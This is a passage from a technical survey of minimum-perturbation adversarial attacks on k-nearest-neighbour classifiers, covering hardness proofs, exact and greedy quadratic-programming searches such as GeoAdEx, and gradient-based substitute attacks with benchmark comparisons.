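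Each node becomes a positive training point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Suppose there are N nodes with g neighbours each. The coordinates form N blocks of N, one block per node. The point for node u has a single 1, in position u, in every block except its own. In its own block it has a 1 in the position of each neighbour of u. If u and v are neighbours, their points share a 1 in two of the blocks, so the squared distance between them is 4 less than it is for nodes that are not neighbours. Extra coordinates, equal to 1 for every point, put all the points at distance α from the origin, where α² = 2(N + g − 3). The points for two neighbours are exactly α apart, and those for other pairs are slightly farther apart.

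The input is at the origin, along with q negative training points. Since q votes out of 2q − 1 are a majority, the input is negative. (The full proof moves all but one of the negative points very slightly, to avoid duplicates.) To change the label, an attacker must move the input to a point y that is at least as close to some q positive points x₁, …, x_q as to the origin. For each xᵢ this means y · xᵢ ≥ α²/2. Adding the q inequalities gives y · (x₁ + … + x_q) ≥ qα²/2, and therefore

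‖y‖ ≥ (qα²/2) / ‖x₁ + … + x_q‖.

The input has to move least when the sum of the q points is longest, which happens when the points are as close together as the construction allows. In a clique, every pair is at the minimum distance α. The origin and the q points are then the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. The centre of the simplex is α√(q/(2(q + 1))) from the origin, which meets the bound exactly. If one pair has no edge, the sum is shorter and the input has to move farther.

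Two graphs with six nodes and three neighbours per node show the gap for q = 3, which corresponds to k = 5. One graph consists of two triangles with matching corners connected. The other has two groups of three nodes, with each node connected to every node in the other group and to none in its own, so it contains no triangle. Both graphs have α² = 12, but ε* is √4.5 (about 2.121) for the first and √4.8 (about 2.191) for the second. Deciding whether ε* is at most √4.5 therefore determines whether the graph contains a triangle.

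The construction uses more than N² dimensions. If the number of dimensions is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time even when k is large, because the bisectors of all pairs of training points cut the space into a number of regions that is polynomial in n for every k, and the label is constant in each region. But the number of dimensions appears in the exponent, so this approach is impractical for images with 784 pixels.

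### Ranking neighbours by another distance

With Euclidean distance, the difficulty comes from larger k, but the problem is already hard with k = 1 under ℓ1 distance and *Hamming distance*, the number of pixels in which two black-and-white images differ. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete under both for every odd k ≥ 1. For ℓ1 with k = 1, this holds even with one training point per class.

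This result does not contradict the linear program for ℓ1 perturbations of a 1-NN classifier, because the two concern different problems. The linear program uses ℓ1 only to measure the attacker's change and still ranks neighbours by Euclidean distance, so the bisectors stay flat. Barceló and colleagues also rank neighbours by ℓ1 distance, which bends the bisectors.

For training points at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the Euclidean bisector is the straight line 2x + y = 5. Under ℓ1, the bisector runs vertically at x = 3 up to the point (3, 0), slants to (1, 2), and continues vertically at x = 1. Neither side is convex, so the region around a training point is no longer a polyhedron that a single quadratic or linear program can describe. In d dimensions, each coordinate of the perturbed input can be below, between or above the corresponding coordinates of the two training points. This gives up to 3ᵈ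 combinations, each with its own linear formula for the bisector.

The hardness proof for ℓ1 uses a version of the knapsack problem. Each item has a weight wᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the question is whether a knapsack with a weight limit can hold at least half the total value. The input is at the origin. The positive training point has coordinates wᵢ, and the negative one has coordinates slightly smaller than wᵢ, with a gap proportional to vᵢ. Increasing coordinate i from zero doesn't change the difference between the distances to the two training points until the coordinate enters that gap, and the change is complete only at wᵢ. Choosing which coordinates to increase is therefore almost the same as choosing whole items, with the size of the perturbation as their total weight. The label changes once the chosen items make up half the total value.

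For example, suppose three items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 1, 2 and 3. The last item alone reaches a value of 3 with the smallest total weight, so ε* = 4. The first two items also reach 3, but they weigh 5 together. For larger k, Barceló and colleagues add equal numbers of positive and negative points near the input. The votes of these added points cancel, so the original two points still decide the label.

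With Hamming distance and one training image per class, the problem is easy. Changing any pixel where the two training images differ and the input matches the image from its own class moves the input one step closer to the other image and one step farther from its own. The hardness proof therefore needs many training images. It starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. Each edge becomes a positive training image, and the pixels that the attacker switches off represent the chosen nodes. If the set misses an edge, the image for that edge remains at least as close to the input as any negative image, so the label stays the same.

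| Classifier's metric | Norm of the change | k = 1 | Fixed odd k ≥ 3, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | ℓ2 | polynomial (quadratic programs) | n^O(k) |
| Euclidean | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | polynomial (linear programs) | n^O(k) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ1 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Hamming | Hamming | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The n^O(k) entry for changes measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ follows from Yang and colleagues' theorem on classifiers made of convex polyhedra. Barceló and colleagues leave the question open for other ℓp metrics with p > 2, and ask whether ℓ2 is the only metric for which the problem is tractable.

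### Solving the hard cases with general-purpose solvers

An NP-complete problem can still be manageable at moderate sizes. Barceló and colleagues tried two kinds of solver on the Hamming problem with k = 1, which includes the example of the handwritten 4 that becomes a 9 after 13 pixel flips. Their integer quadratic program gives each pixel a 0-or-1 variable and minimises the number of changed pixels, while requiring the nearest training image to have the other label. Additional 0-or-1 variables record which training image of each class is nearest.

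The alternative is a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The encoding uses the fact that, under Hamming distance, an image is closer to training image o than to training image s exactly when it agrees with o on more than half of the pixels where o and s differ. The solver selects some o from the other class and enforces this condition against every s from the input's own class. A binary search over the number of permitted changes then finds the minimum.

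This requires one condition for every pair of training images with different labels. A thousand images split evenly between two classes give 250,000 conditions. All 60,000 MNIST images, split into one digit against the other nine, would give roughly 324 million.

The researchers ran everything on a 2020 MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory, using MNIST and random black-and-white vectors with random labels. They report that explanations took less than two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, though their discussion mentions only up to a thousand points. On the random vectors, the integer program scaled much better than SAT, but its solver (Gurobi) used eight threads and the SAT solver only one. For ℓ1, they used an existing mixed-integer program by Claudio Contardo and colleagues. All the experiments used k = 1, so they don't show how quickly solvers slow down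 as k grows.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard for both ensembles of decision trees and neural networks. Tree ensembles resemble k-NN more closely, since the number of candidate regions grows exponentially with the number of trees, as it does with k. In a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), each unit is either on or off, so the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional unit.

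NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so typical inputs may still be easy. The clique construction places training points at almost identical distances from each other, so the answer depends on tiny differences. There is no reason to expect such an arrangement in photographs or medical records. The knapsack construction for ℓ1 depends on large numbers. Standard methods solve knapsack problems quickly when the weights are small whole numbers, like 8-bit pixel values, so two ordinary images would not reproduce the difficulty.

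Real datasets also let an algorithm skip most of the computation, as screening does for 1-NN on MNIST. Yang and colleagues found that most of the potential regions of random forests trained on real data were empty, and called searching all of them wasteful. None of this guarantees that a given k-NN problem will be easy.

The hardness theorems concern the shortest perturbation, so they do not protect a classifier from an attacker who only needs one that is short enough. Moving an input towards a cluster of training points from another class usually provides a starting point. To find the shortest perturbation exactly when k > 1, the natural approach is to examine only cells near the input. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues do this by searching outwards until they reach a cell with a different label.

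## Searching the cells around an input when k is larger than one

A large training set has too many order-k cells to check, so practical attacks for k > 1 solve quadratic programs for only some of them. How small a perturbation they find depends on which cells they choose. A one-dimensional example with k = 3 illustrates this. The input is at 1, class A has training points at 0, 2 and 3, and class B has training points at −10, 9, 10 and 11.

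| Three nearest training points | Where | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −10, 0, 2 | below −3.5 | A |
| 0, 2, 3 | −3.5 to 4.5 | A |
| 2, 3, 9 | 4.5 to 6 | A |
| 3, 9, 10 | 6 to 7 | B |
| 9, 10, 11 | above 7 | B |

The input has label A and the label first changes at 6, so ε* = 5.

### Cells that contain a training point

The exact region-based attack of Yang and colleagues solves one program for every cell whose label differs from the input's. Their approximate version takes the training points closest to the input among those with a different label, and searches only the cells that contain them. It computes the point in each of these cells nearest to the input and keeps the closest one. For k = 3, they used 50 training points.

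With k = 1, every cell contains exactly one training point (barring duplicates), so the approximation leaves out only cells around more distant points. With k = 3, many cells contain no training point. In the example, the points at 9, 10 and 11 all lie in the cell that begins at 7, so the attack returns a perturbation of length 6 and never searches the cell between 6 and 7. The point at −10 does not help. Its cell has label A because two of the three training points nearest to it belong to class A. For k larger than one, an implementation therefore has to check the vote in each cell it searches. Yang and colleagues reason that a cell containing a training point with a different label from the input must itself have a different label, which is true for k = 1 but not always for larger k.

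Searching more cells does not solve the problem, because the attack cannot search more cells than there are training points of other classes. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tried to give the attack more time on two small datasets, but it ran out of cells to search.

Yang and colleagues compared the approximate region-based attack with three earlier attacks on 3-NN classifiers, using the same nine datasets and norm as for k = 1. One earlier attack moved the input towards the centre of the nearest training points of the other class, another used only the classifier's outputs, and the third followed the gradient of a smoothed classifier. The region-based attack had the smallest mean perturbation on all nine datasets. Its mean was 60% below that of the best earlier attack on both pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, but only 5% below on Fourclass, which has two features.

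### Choosing the votes greedily

Wang, Liu and colleagues start from the votes an attacker needs. For k = 3 and two classes, each of their QPs fixes two other-class points and one own-class point to exclude. With 6,000 training images per class, there are about 18 million pairs of other-class points, each with 6,000 possible exclusions. Their attack, QP-greedy, therefore makes these choices one at a time.

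The attack first selects (k + 1)/2 training points that share a label other than the input's. For k = 3, the researchers suggest taking the one closest to the input and then trying partners in order of their distance from it. The attack then solves a quadratic program (QP) to move the input closer to every selected point than to any point of its own class. If no such position exists, the attack selects another group. In the example, no position is closer to both −10 and 9 than to the three class A points.

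After solving a QP, the attack can relax it, because (k − 1)/2 own-class points are allowed to be closer. Removing a constraint whose dual multiplier is zero leaves the optimum unchanged, so the attack picks own-class points with positive multipliers, drops their constraints and solves the QP again.

In the example, the attack selects 9 and 10. To be closer to both than to 0, 2 and 3, the perturbed input must be at 6.5 or above, the midpoint of 3 and 10, so the QP gives a perturbation of length 5.5. Only the constraint that compares 10 with 3 has a positive multiplier. After the attack excludes 3, the limit falls to 6, the midpoint of 2 and 10, and the length to 5, which is the exact answer. The attack doesn't need any training point to lie in the target cell. But it uses only one group of voters and one set of exclusions, and in other cases a different combination could give a shorter perturbation.

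Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 correctly classified images from a version of MNIST with only the digits 8 and 0. They compared it with moving each image straight towards a nearby cluster of (k + 1)/2 images of the other digit.

| k | Greedy QP, mean ℓ2 length | Towards a cluster, mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.494 | 2.894 |
| 3 | 3.089 | 3.718 |
| 5 | 3.417 | 3.903 |
| 7 | 3.636 | 4.085 |
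| 9 | 3.786 | 4.173 |

The greedy attack's advantage shrinks from 17% at k = 3 to 9% at k = 9. The mean norm of its adversarial examples rises by about half between k = 1 and k = 9. Upper bounds alone can't show whether this is because more neighbours make the classifier more robust or because the greedy choices get worse as the number of combinations grows.

### Searching outwards from the input

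GeoAdEx, the algorithm of Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, moves from cell to neighbouring cell, always through the closest facet it has not yet crossed. In 2019, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis had designed the same kind of search for neural networks, where the cells are the regions on which the network is linear.

The algorithm keeps a priority queue, a list from which it can always remove the item with the smallest value. The items are facets, and the value of each is its distance from the input. The algorithm also keeps a table of the cells it has visited, since several facets can lead to the same cell. In the example, it runs as follows:

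1. The input lies in the cell of {0, 2, 3}. This cell has facets at 4.5 and −3.5, which enter the queue with distances 3.5 and 4.5.
2. The algorithm removes the facet at distance 3.5 and enters the cell of {2, 3, 9}, which also has label A. The new facet here is the one at 6. It leads to a cell with label B, so the algorithm records its distance, 5, as an upper bound on ε* and adds the facet to the queue.
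3. The facet at distance 4.5 is now the closest one in the queue. The algorithm crosses it and enters the cell of {−10, 0, 2}, which has label A and no new facets.
4. The algorithm removes the facet at distance 5. The cell behind it has label B, so the search ends with ε* = 5.

The algorithm found the right answer in step 2, but it had not yet ruled out a cell with label B starting just beyond the facet at −3.5, less than 5 units from the input.

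A straight line from the input to the closest point where the label changes shows why the stopping rule gives the optimum in general. The line crosses a series of facets, none of them farther from the input than ε*. The first is in the queue from the start. Whenever the algorithm removes one of these facets, it enters the next cell on the line and adds the next facet, unless it has already done so. So until the search ends, the queue always contains a facet at distance ε* or less. The algorithm always removes the closest facet, so it never removes one farther away than ε*. Every facet that leads to a different label is at least ε* away, so the one that ends the search is at exactly that distance. If the algorithm stops early, the distance of the last facet it removed is a lower bound on ε*.

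### Testing whether a bisector carries a facet

When the algorithm enters a cell, it must find which of the k(n − k) candidate bisectors contain facets. In the example, the starting cell has 12 candidates, and only those at 4.5 and −3.5 are facets. The bisector of 2 and 9, at 5.5, is not a facet because an input moving towards it leaves the cell at 4.5, where 9 replaces 0.

For each candidate bisector, GeoAdEx solves a QP to find the point closest to the input that lies both in the cell and on the bisector. If such a point exists, the bisector carries a facet, and the distance from the input to the point is the distance to the facet. Otherwise, the bisector is inactive. GeoAdEx uses the greedy dual solver from the k = 1 method, which also detects inactive bisectors because the dual objective grows without limit when the QP has no solution. The solver must determine from a finite number of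 steps whether the objective is converging, so the implementation also checks that the constraints hold and that multipliers are positive only where a constraint holds with equality.

As in the screening for k = 1, the algorithm can use a known upper bound on ε* to discard any bisector farther away than that bound without solving a QP. It can also abandon a QP once the dual objective shows that the facet is too far away. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues therefore start with an upper bound from the faster gradient attack of Sitawarin and Wagner. Without this initial bound, total runtime roughly doubled on Covtype and quadrupled on Fourclass.

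### From order-k neighbours to order-1 neighbours

Even after these reductions, a training set of 15,000 points and k = 5 gives 74,975 candidate bisectors for each cell. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues prove a theorem that lowers this number. If crossing a facet replaces one of the k neighbours with an outside point x, then the ordinary (order-1) Voronoi cell of x must share a boundary with the ordinary cell of at least one of the k neighbours.

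To see why in two dimensions, let y be a point on the facet. The circle around y that passes through x also passes through the neighbour that x replaces. The other k − 1 neighbours are inside this circle, and all other training points are outside. As a point moves in a straight line from x to y, the circle around it that passes through x stays within the original circle. At the start x is the nearest training point, and if the moving point leaves the ordinary cell of x, some other training point has just become equally near. That training point lies within the original circle, so it is one of the k neighbours. If the moving point reaches y without leaving the cell, which can happen only for k = 1, the training point that ties with x is the neighbour that x replaces. The same argument works in higher dimensions with spheres.

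If no ordinary cell has more than ℓ neighbours, the theorem leaves at most k²ℓ bisectors to test. This greatly reduces the work if ℓ is small. But in high dimensions an ordinary cell can have very many neighbours, and finding them requires much of the computation that the algorithm was meant to avoid.

The version of GeoAdEx run for k > 1 therefore replaces the true neighbours of each ordinary cell with the m closest training points outside the current set of k. With m = 20 and k = 5, that leaves at most 500 bisectors per cell. However, a point with an adjacent cell may not be among the m closest. In the example, the closest outside point to each of 0, 2 and 3 is at 9, so with m = 1 the search would never find the facet at −3.5. This does no harm here, but if a cell with label B had started just beyond that facet, the search would have missed the shortest perturbation.

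With this approximation, the algorithm no longer guarantees an optimal answer, or a lower bound if it stops early. Because the approximation omits some constraints, it can also make a cell look larger than it is, so a facet may seem closer than it is or seem to exist when it doesn't. The algorithm avoids this for facets that lead to a different label by using all the constraints, so its final answer is still a perturbation that changes the label, and its norm is an upper bound on ε*.

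### How GeoAdEx compares with the other attacks

Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues compared the approximate version with the region-based attack, the greedy QP attack and the gradient attack on seven datasets, with k = 3, 5 and 7. They averaged the results over ten runs, each with 100 random test points and a different split into training and test data. They set m to 20 and limited the search to 100 seconds per test point, after which GeoAdEx returned the best perturbation it had found.

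The gradient attack was the best of the three rival attacks in all 21 comparisons. The table shows GeoAdEx's mean ℓ2 distance divided by that of the gradient attack, so a value below 1 means that GeoAdEx's mean distance was smaller. An asterisk marks results where the two attacks' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

| Dataset | Points | Features | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
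| Australian | 490 | 14 | 0.860* | 0.971 | 1.005 |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 0.750* | 0.814* | 0.852 |
| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 0.745* | 0.840* | 0.955 |
| Fourclass | 662 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 20 | 0.964 | 0.866* | 0.908 |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 1.021 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 12,000 | 25 | 0.971 | 0.990 | 1.018 |

On average, GeoAdEx reduced the distance by 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. The averages depend heavily on Covtype, Diabetes and, for k = 5 and 7, the artificial Gaussian data. At k = 7, the gradient attack was slightly better on three datasets, and the intervals overlap on all seven. Most of the differences in the table are too small to rely on, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two attacks are equally good.

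It is odd that GeoAdEx did worse than the gradient attack at all, since it starts from that attack's answer and returns it if it finds nothing better. GeoAdEx may have started from a shorter run of the attack than the one in the comparison. On Covtype, GeoAdEx took 727 seconds including this initial run, while the gradient attack alone took 1,225 seconds.

Elsewhere GeoAdEx was slower, and the researchers report that it took up to ten times as long as the next-best attack. In their detailed figures, it took 0.6 to 6.6 times as long as the gradient attack and up to 24 times as long as the greedy QP attack. The runtimes are identical to the second for k = 3, 5 and 7, which is hard to believe of three separate measurements, so they provide little evidence of how the runtime grows with k.

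For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave every attack the same amount of time on the Australian, Covtype and Diabetes datasets. With about one second per test point, at least one other attack did better than GeoAdEx on Australian and Diabetes. With more time, GeoAdEx's mean distance was 10% to 20% below that of the best other attack, because GeoAdEx searched farther from the input while the others hardly improved.

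The choice of m also affects how often the search runs out of time. On Diabetes, this happened on 41 of 100 test points with m = 5, on 10 with m = 60 and on 17 with m = 120. If m is too small, the search misses nearby cells with a different label and carries on outwards, while if m is too large, each cell takes so long that the search can check only a few.

### Why overlapping classes favour an outward search

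GeoAdEx gains most when training points of different classes are mixed together. Small cells with a different label then tend to lie close to the input, and many of them contain no training point. A search outward from the input reaches these cells early, while an attack that targets particular training points or clusters can easily miss them.

One experiment tested this on two classes drawn from Gaussian distributions in 20 dimensions, varying the distance between their centres. GeoAdEx's advantage grew as the centres moved closer together. In the main comparison, with the centres one standard deviation apart and k = 7, the region-based attack's mean distance was 0.220, about five times GeoAdEx's 0.043. The gradient attack's was 0.046, close to GeoAdEx's, so the weakness is mainly in attacks that search a fixed list of cells.

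At that separation, no classifier can label more than about 69% of inputs correctly, and the k-NN classifiers in the experiment labelled 64% to 66% correctly for k > 1. GeoAdEx's clearest advantage over the region-based attack is therefore on a problem where the classifier often mislabels even unperturbed inputs. On Fashion-MNIST, where the classifiers were about 80% accurate, GeoAdEx was within 3% of the gradient attack for every k.

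### Exact solvers since 2021

Researchers who study counterfactual explanations have instead used one large program to cover all the cells at once. In *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023) gave each training point a 0-or-1 variable, equal to 1 if the point is among the k nearest to the perturbed input. Another variable is the radius of a ball around the perturbed input. Points with a 1 must lie inside the ball or on its surface, and points with a 0 must lie outside it or on its surface. Exactly k variables must be 1, and at most (k − 1)/2 of those may belong to the original input's class. The solver minimises the distance between the original and perturbed inputs. The number of 0-or-1 variables is n whatever the value of k, but the solver may still have to try exponentially many combinations.

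Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, made this formulation faster for two-class classifiers that rank neighbours by ℓ1 distance. They first discard training points too far away to matter. Suppose a perturbation of length D already changes the predicted class, and the k training points nearest the perturbed input are within R of it. Any better solution lies within D of the original input, so it is at most 2D + R from those k points. A training point more than 3D + R from the original input is more than 2D + R from the better solution, so it can't be among that solution's k nearest.

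The algorithm then solves a simplified problem that leaves out most of the input's own class and treats groups of training points from the other class as single units. Both changes can only make the label easier to flip, so the optimum of the simplified problem is a lower bound on that of the full problem. If the solution also flips the full classifier's label, it is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the own-class neighbours it had left out, separates the relevant points from their groups and solves again.

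Contardo and colleagues tested the methods on random subsets of nine datasets, with at most 500 to 4,000 points and k between 5 and 35. Each problem had a limit of one hour on a single processor thread. The average time fell from 780 seconds for the original formulation to 451 seconds for the best new method, counting unfinished runs as one hour. No method solved more than about 70% of the problems within the limit. The best method used constraint programming, which only handles whole numbers. The researchers had to scale and round the features to use it, so its answers are exact only up to that rounding.

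In *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals*, Magagnini and De Leone (2025) also find counterfactuals for two-class k-NN by solving an optimisation problem. Barceló and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lamothe and colleagues among the work that uses integer or constraint programming. Contardo and colleagues' experiments reach much larger values of k than GeoAdEx's, but they use fewer training points and take far more time per input. The two sets of results also can't be compared directly, because the classifiers rank neighbours by different distances.

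Exact search has become much faster for tree ensembles. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes a method that compresses an ensemble into labelled boxes and builds a search tree over them once. It can then find the closest box with a different label in milliseconds. The preparation is worthwhile when the same classifier must be searched for many inputs. The method would be harder to apply to k-NN, because order-k cells are general polyhedra rather than boxes, and listing them in advance is infeasible for large training sets.

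## Gradient attacks on a smoothed version of the vote

GeoAdEx takes its initial upper bound from a gradient attack, which doesn't require solving quadratic programs or finding the facets of a cell. Such attacks replace the vote with a smooth function of the distances to the training points, then change the input step by step in the direction that most improves that function for the attacker. If the perturbation changes the real classifier's label, its length is an upper bound on ε*, however crude the smooth function is.

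### A soft version of 1-NN

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used this idea for k = 1. Every training point xᵢ gets a weight of exp(−‖xᵢ − z‖²), and a class's score is its share of the total weight. The closest points dominate, but every point contributes, so the scores vary smoothly with z.

In the two-pixel example, the dark image coincides with the input and the bright one is one unit away. The weights are 1 and 0.368, so the bright class has a score of 0.269. The gradient of this score is (0.236, 0.315). It is perpendicular to the bisector, so following it leads to the shortest ℓ2 perturbation.

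Papernot and colleagues used the *fast gradient sign method*, which takes only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every pixel by the same amount. In the example, this moves both pixels up equally, which is the best direction for ℓ∞. They tested whether adversarial examples made for one classifier also fool others. They changed each pixel by 0.25 or 0.3 and did not look for the smallest perturbation.

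With many training points, the soft classifier can disagree with the real one. Suppose the nearest point belongs to class A at a squared distance of 1, and three points of class B are at a squared distance of 2. The 1-NN label is A, but the three B points have a combined weight of 0.406, compared with 0.368 for the A point, so the soft label is B. Multiplying the squared distances by a large constant would make the two classifiers agree more often, but the gradient would then be almost zero except near the boundary.

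Evidence on how well such substitutes work is mixed. In the MNIST comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the substitute attack came within 8% of the exact mean and did better than moving straight towards nearby images. But Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found that a direct attack using the training points lowered accuracy more than an attack on a smoothed substitute.

### A sigmoid for larger k

For k > 1, a training point has a vote if its distance from the input is at most η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. How far inside that limit it lies makes no difference. Sitawarin and Wagner's first attack, from 2019, approximates this rule with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. It selects m training points of another class, later called *guide samples*, and minimises

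Σ σ(‖gᵢ − (z + δ)‖ − η), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)).

Each term is close to 1 while guide sample gᵢ is well outside the limit and close to 0 once it is well inside, so the sum roughly counts the guide samples that do not yet have a vote. Another term penalises long perturbations. To save time, the attack chooses the guide samples once at the start. It also fixes η at the average distance from a training point to its k-th nearest neighbour.

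Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attack on MNIST with k = 75 and 60,000 training images. It reduced accuracy from 95.7% to 9.9%, and the successful perturbations had a mean ℓ2 length of 6.57. Moving each image towards the average image of another class reduced accuracy further, to 5.9%, but the perturbations were longer, with a mean length of 8.61.

Sitawarin and Wagner soon dropped the sigmoid, having seen no noticeable difference without it. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), they minimised the sum of squared distances to 100 guide samples. On raw pixels, this sum equals 100 times the squared distance to the guide samples' average, plus a constant, so the best perturbation for this loss lies on the straight line towards that average. Even so, the mean perturbation length on MNIST with k = 75 was 3.14, less than half the earlier figure.

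The two classifiers may not be identical, since their accuracies differ by about one percentage point and the first experiment may have used cosine distance. The later attack also ran for more steps and searched more finely for the right length penalty. Most of the drop probably comes from a better-tuned attack rather than a less robust classifier. Sitawarin and Wagner thought even the new attack had probably missed the smallest perturbations.

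### The 2020 loss

Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack replaces the sigmoid with a *hinge*, a function that is zero up to some point and rises from there. It minimises

Σ max{wᵢ(‖gᵢ − (z + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖².

The sum runs over m guide samples. The weight wᵢ is 1 if gᵢ belongs to another class and −1 if it belongs to the input's true class. A guide sample from another class therefore adds to the loss until its distance from the input falls below η, and one from the true class adds to the loss until its distance exceeds η. The term is then zero, so moving the input further in the same direction does not reduce it.

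The constant Δ is a small positive number such as 0.00001. Without it, the loss could be zero when guide samples of both classes are exactly η away, and the label would then depend on how the classifier breaks ties.

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises long perturbations. If c is too large, the input stays where it is, and if it is too small, the input moves farther than necessary. The attack finds a suitable value by binary search, raising c after a success and lowering it after a failure. It keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 by writing the pixel as a function whose values always lie in this range and optimising the function's argument.

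Sitawarin and Wagner chose the hinge because the sigmoid's exponential can exceed the range of numbers a computer can represent when distances are large. Euclidean distances can be that large, while cosine distances stay within a narrow range. The sigmoid also flattens quickly. With the 2019 settings, its slope for a guide sample three units beyond the limit is about 40,000 times smaller than for one at the limit, so the more distant sample hardly influences the search. Distant guide samples still influence the search when the hinge is used.

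### Keeping the threshold and the guide samples up to date

A threshold that suits the original input can be wrong for the perturbed one. In the earlier one-dimensional example with k = 3, the input is at 1, class A has training points at 0, 2 and 3, and class B has points at −10, 9, 10 and 11. The label changes at 6. With m = 4, the initial guide samples are 9 and 10 from class B and 0 and 2 from class A. The third-nearest neighbour is at 3, a distance of 2 from the input, so η = 2.

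If η stays at 2, the hinge terms are all zero only once both 9 and 10 are within 2 units, which happens at 8. The perturbation is then 7 units long. Moving 5 units, to 6, would be enough, but the third-nearest neighbour there is 4 units away, so a threshold of 2 is too strict.

The guide samples can also become outdated, because the input may approach points of its own class that were not among the closest at the start. In the example, the point at 3 matters more than the one at 0 once the input has moved right. The 2020 attack therefore recomputes both η and the guide samples every p steps. Updating at every step would be best but requires a new neighbour search, so Sitawarin and Wagner recommend a p of roughly 10 to 100 and use 20.

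### Guide samples from the true class

The 2019 attack usually took all its guide samples from one other class. The 2020 attack takes half of its guide samples from the true class, choosing the closest points. This changes the direction of the search, as shown by the case k = 1 with one guide sample from the true class and one from another class.

In the earlier example, the input is at (0, 0), the own-class point is at (0, 1) and the other-class point is at (4, 0). A loss that only attracts the input to (4, 0) moves it straight towards that point. If the loss also pushes the input away from (0, 1), the terms in ‖z + δ‖² cancel, as they did in the quadratic program, and the step points along (4, 0) − (0, 1) = (4, −1). This direction is perpendicular to the bisector, so the input reaches the bisector by a shorter route.

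This works only while both hinge terms are positive. Between updates of η, the own-class term falls to zero as soon as the input moves slightly away from (0, 1), and only the attraction to (4, 0) remains. Infrequent updates may therefore be one reason the attack does not reach the exact optimum even for k = 1.

Sitawarin and Wagner suggest starting with m = k + 1 when k is odd. Using fewer guide samples takes less time and generally leads to shorter perturbations. If the attack fails, one can try a larger m, which the algorithm then lowers gradually after each success.

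### Starting points and saved results

A gradient search can stop at a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss, before the label has changed. This is most likely when a neural network processes the input before the vote. The attack therefore runs q + 1 times. The first run starts from the input with a little random noise, and the other q start from the closest training points that the classifier assigns to another class. Those q runs start with a successful adversarial example, so the attack only has to shrink the perturbation. The experiments use q = 3, and the four runs can run in parallel.

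The search can also go further than needed to change the label. In the one-dimensional example, the updated guide samples near the boundary are 2 and 3 from class A and 9 and 10 from class B. The label changes at 6, where class B wins two of the three votes, but the hinge terms don't reach zero until 6.5, where 3 drops out of the two nearest neighbours. The extra distance arises because the loss requires two A points to be outside the threshold.

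To avoid returning such an overshoot, the attack classifies the perturbed input at regular intervals and saves the shortest perturbation that has changed the label so far. The 2019 attack checked only after steps 320, 360 and 400, so it could miss a much shorter perturbation that it reached at another step.

On the full MNIST training set with k = 5, these changes reduced the mean length from 3.32 to 2.19 for 100 correctly classified test images. The older attack failed on three of the images, while the new one succeeded on all 100.

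### Training a network to imitate the vote

A smooth substitute can also be learned. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network with one fully connected layer to predict the outcome of the vote. Any gradient attack can then use this network without searching for neighbours at each step.

The training loss has two parts. The first penalises a low probability for the winning label. The second compares the network's output with the whole distribution of votes. For example, if 50 of 75 neighbours are 3s and 25 are 5s, the network should assign a probability of two thirds to 3 and one third to 5. The second part gives the attack information about how close the vote is, which the winning label alone does not provide.

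Li and colleagues ran k-NN on features from an image-classifying network instead of raw pixels. They compared gradient attacks on the network's ordinary output with the same attacks on the smoothed vote. The table shows k-NN accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "One step" is the fast gradient sign method, and "repeated" takes several smaller steps of the same kind. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

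| Dataset | No attack | One step, ordinary output | One step, imitation | Repeated, ordinary output | Repeated, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98 | 44.48 | 15.28 | 2.14 | 1.03 |
| SVHN | 88.37 | 23.59 | 16.37 | 15.26 | 9.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.87 | 23.23 | 11.87 | 5.82 | 7.54 |

The imitation helped in five of the six comparisons, most with a single step on MNIST. With repeated steps, the ordinary attack already caused most of the loss in accuracy, and on Fashion-MNIST it did better than the imitation. A plausible reason is that k-NN used the same features as the network under attack, so a perturbation that made one misclassify an image often had the same effect on the other.

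The imitation's accuracy on unperturbed images was within one percentage point of k-NN's on all three datasets. Their decision boundaries may still differ, and an attacker needs an accurate boundary to find a short perturbation. The table also shows success only under a fixed limit on pixel changes, which gives little information about ε*. Li and colleagues tested their attack against the 2018 design of Papernot and McDaniel, which combines votes from several layers of a network. They report that it reduced accuracy on MNIST to 5.71% with a mean ℓ2 perturbation length of 1.49, while the 2019 attack of Sitawarin and Wagner reduced accuracy to 17.44% with a mean length of 3.48.

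### A comparison on 3s and 5s

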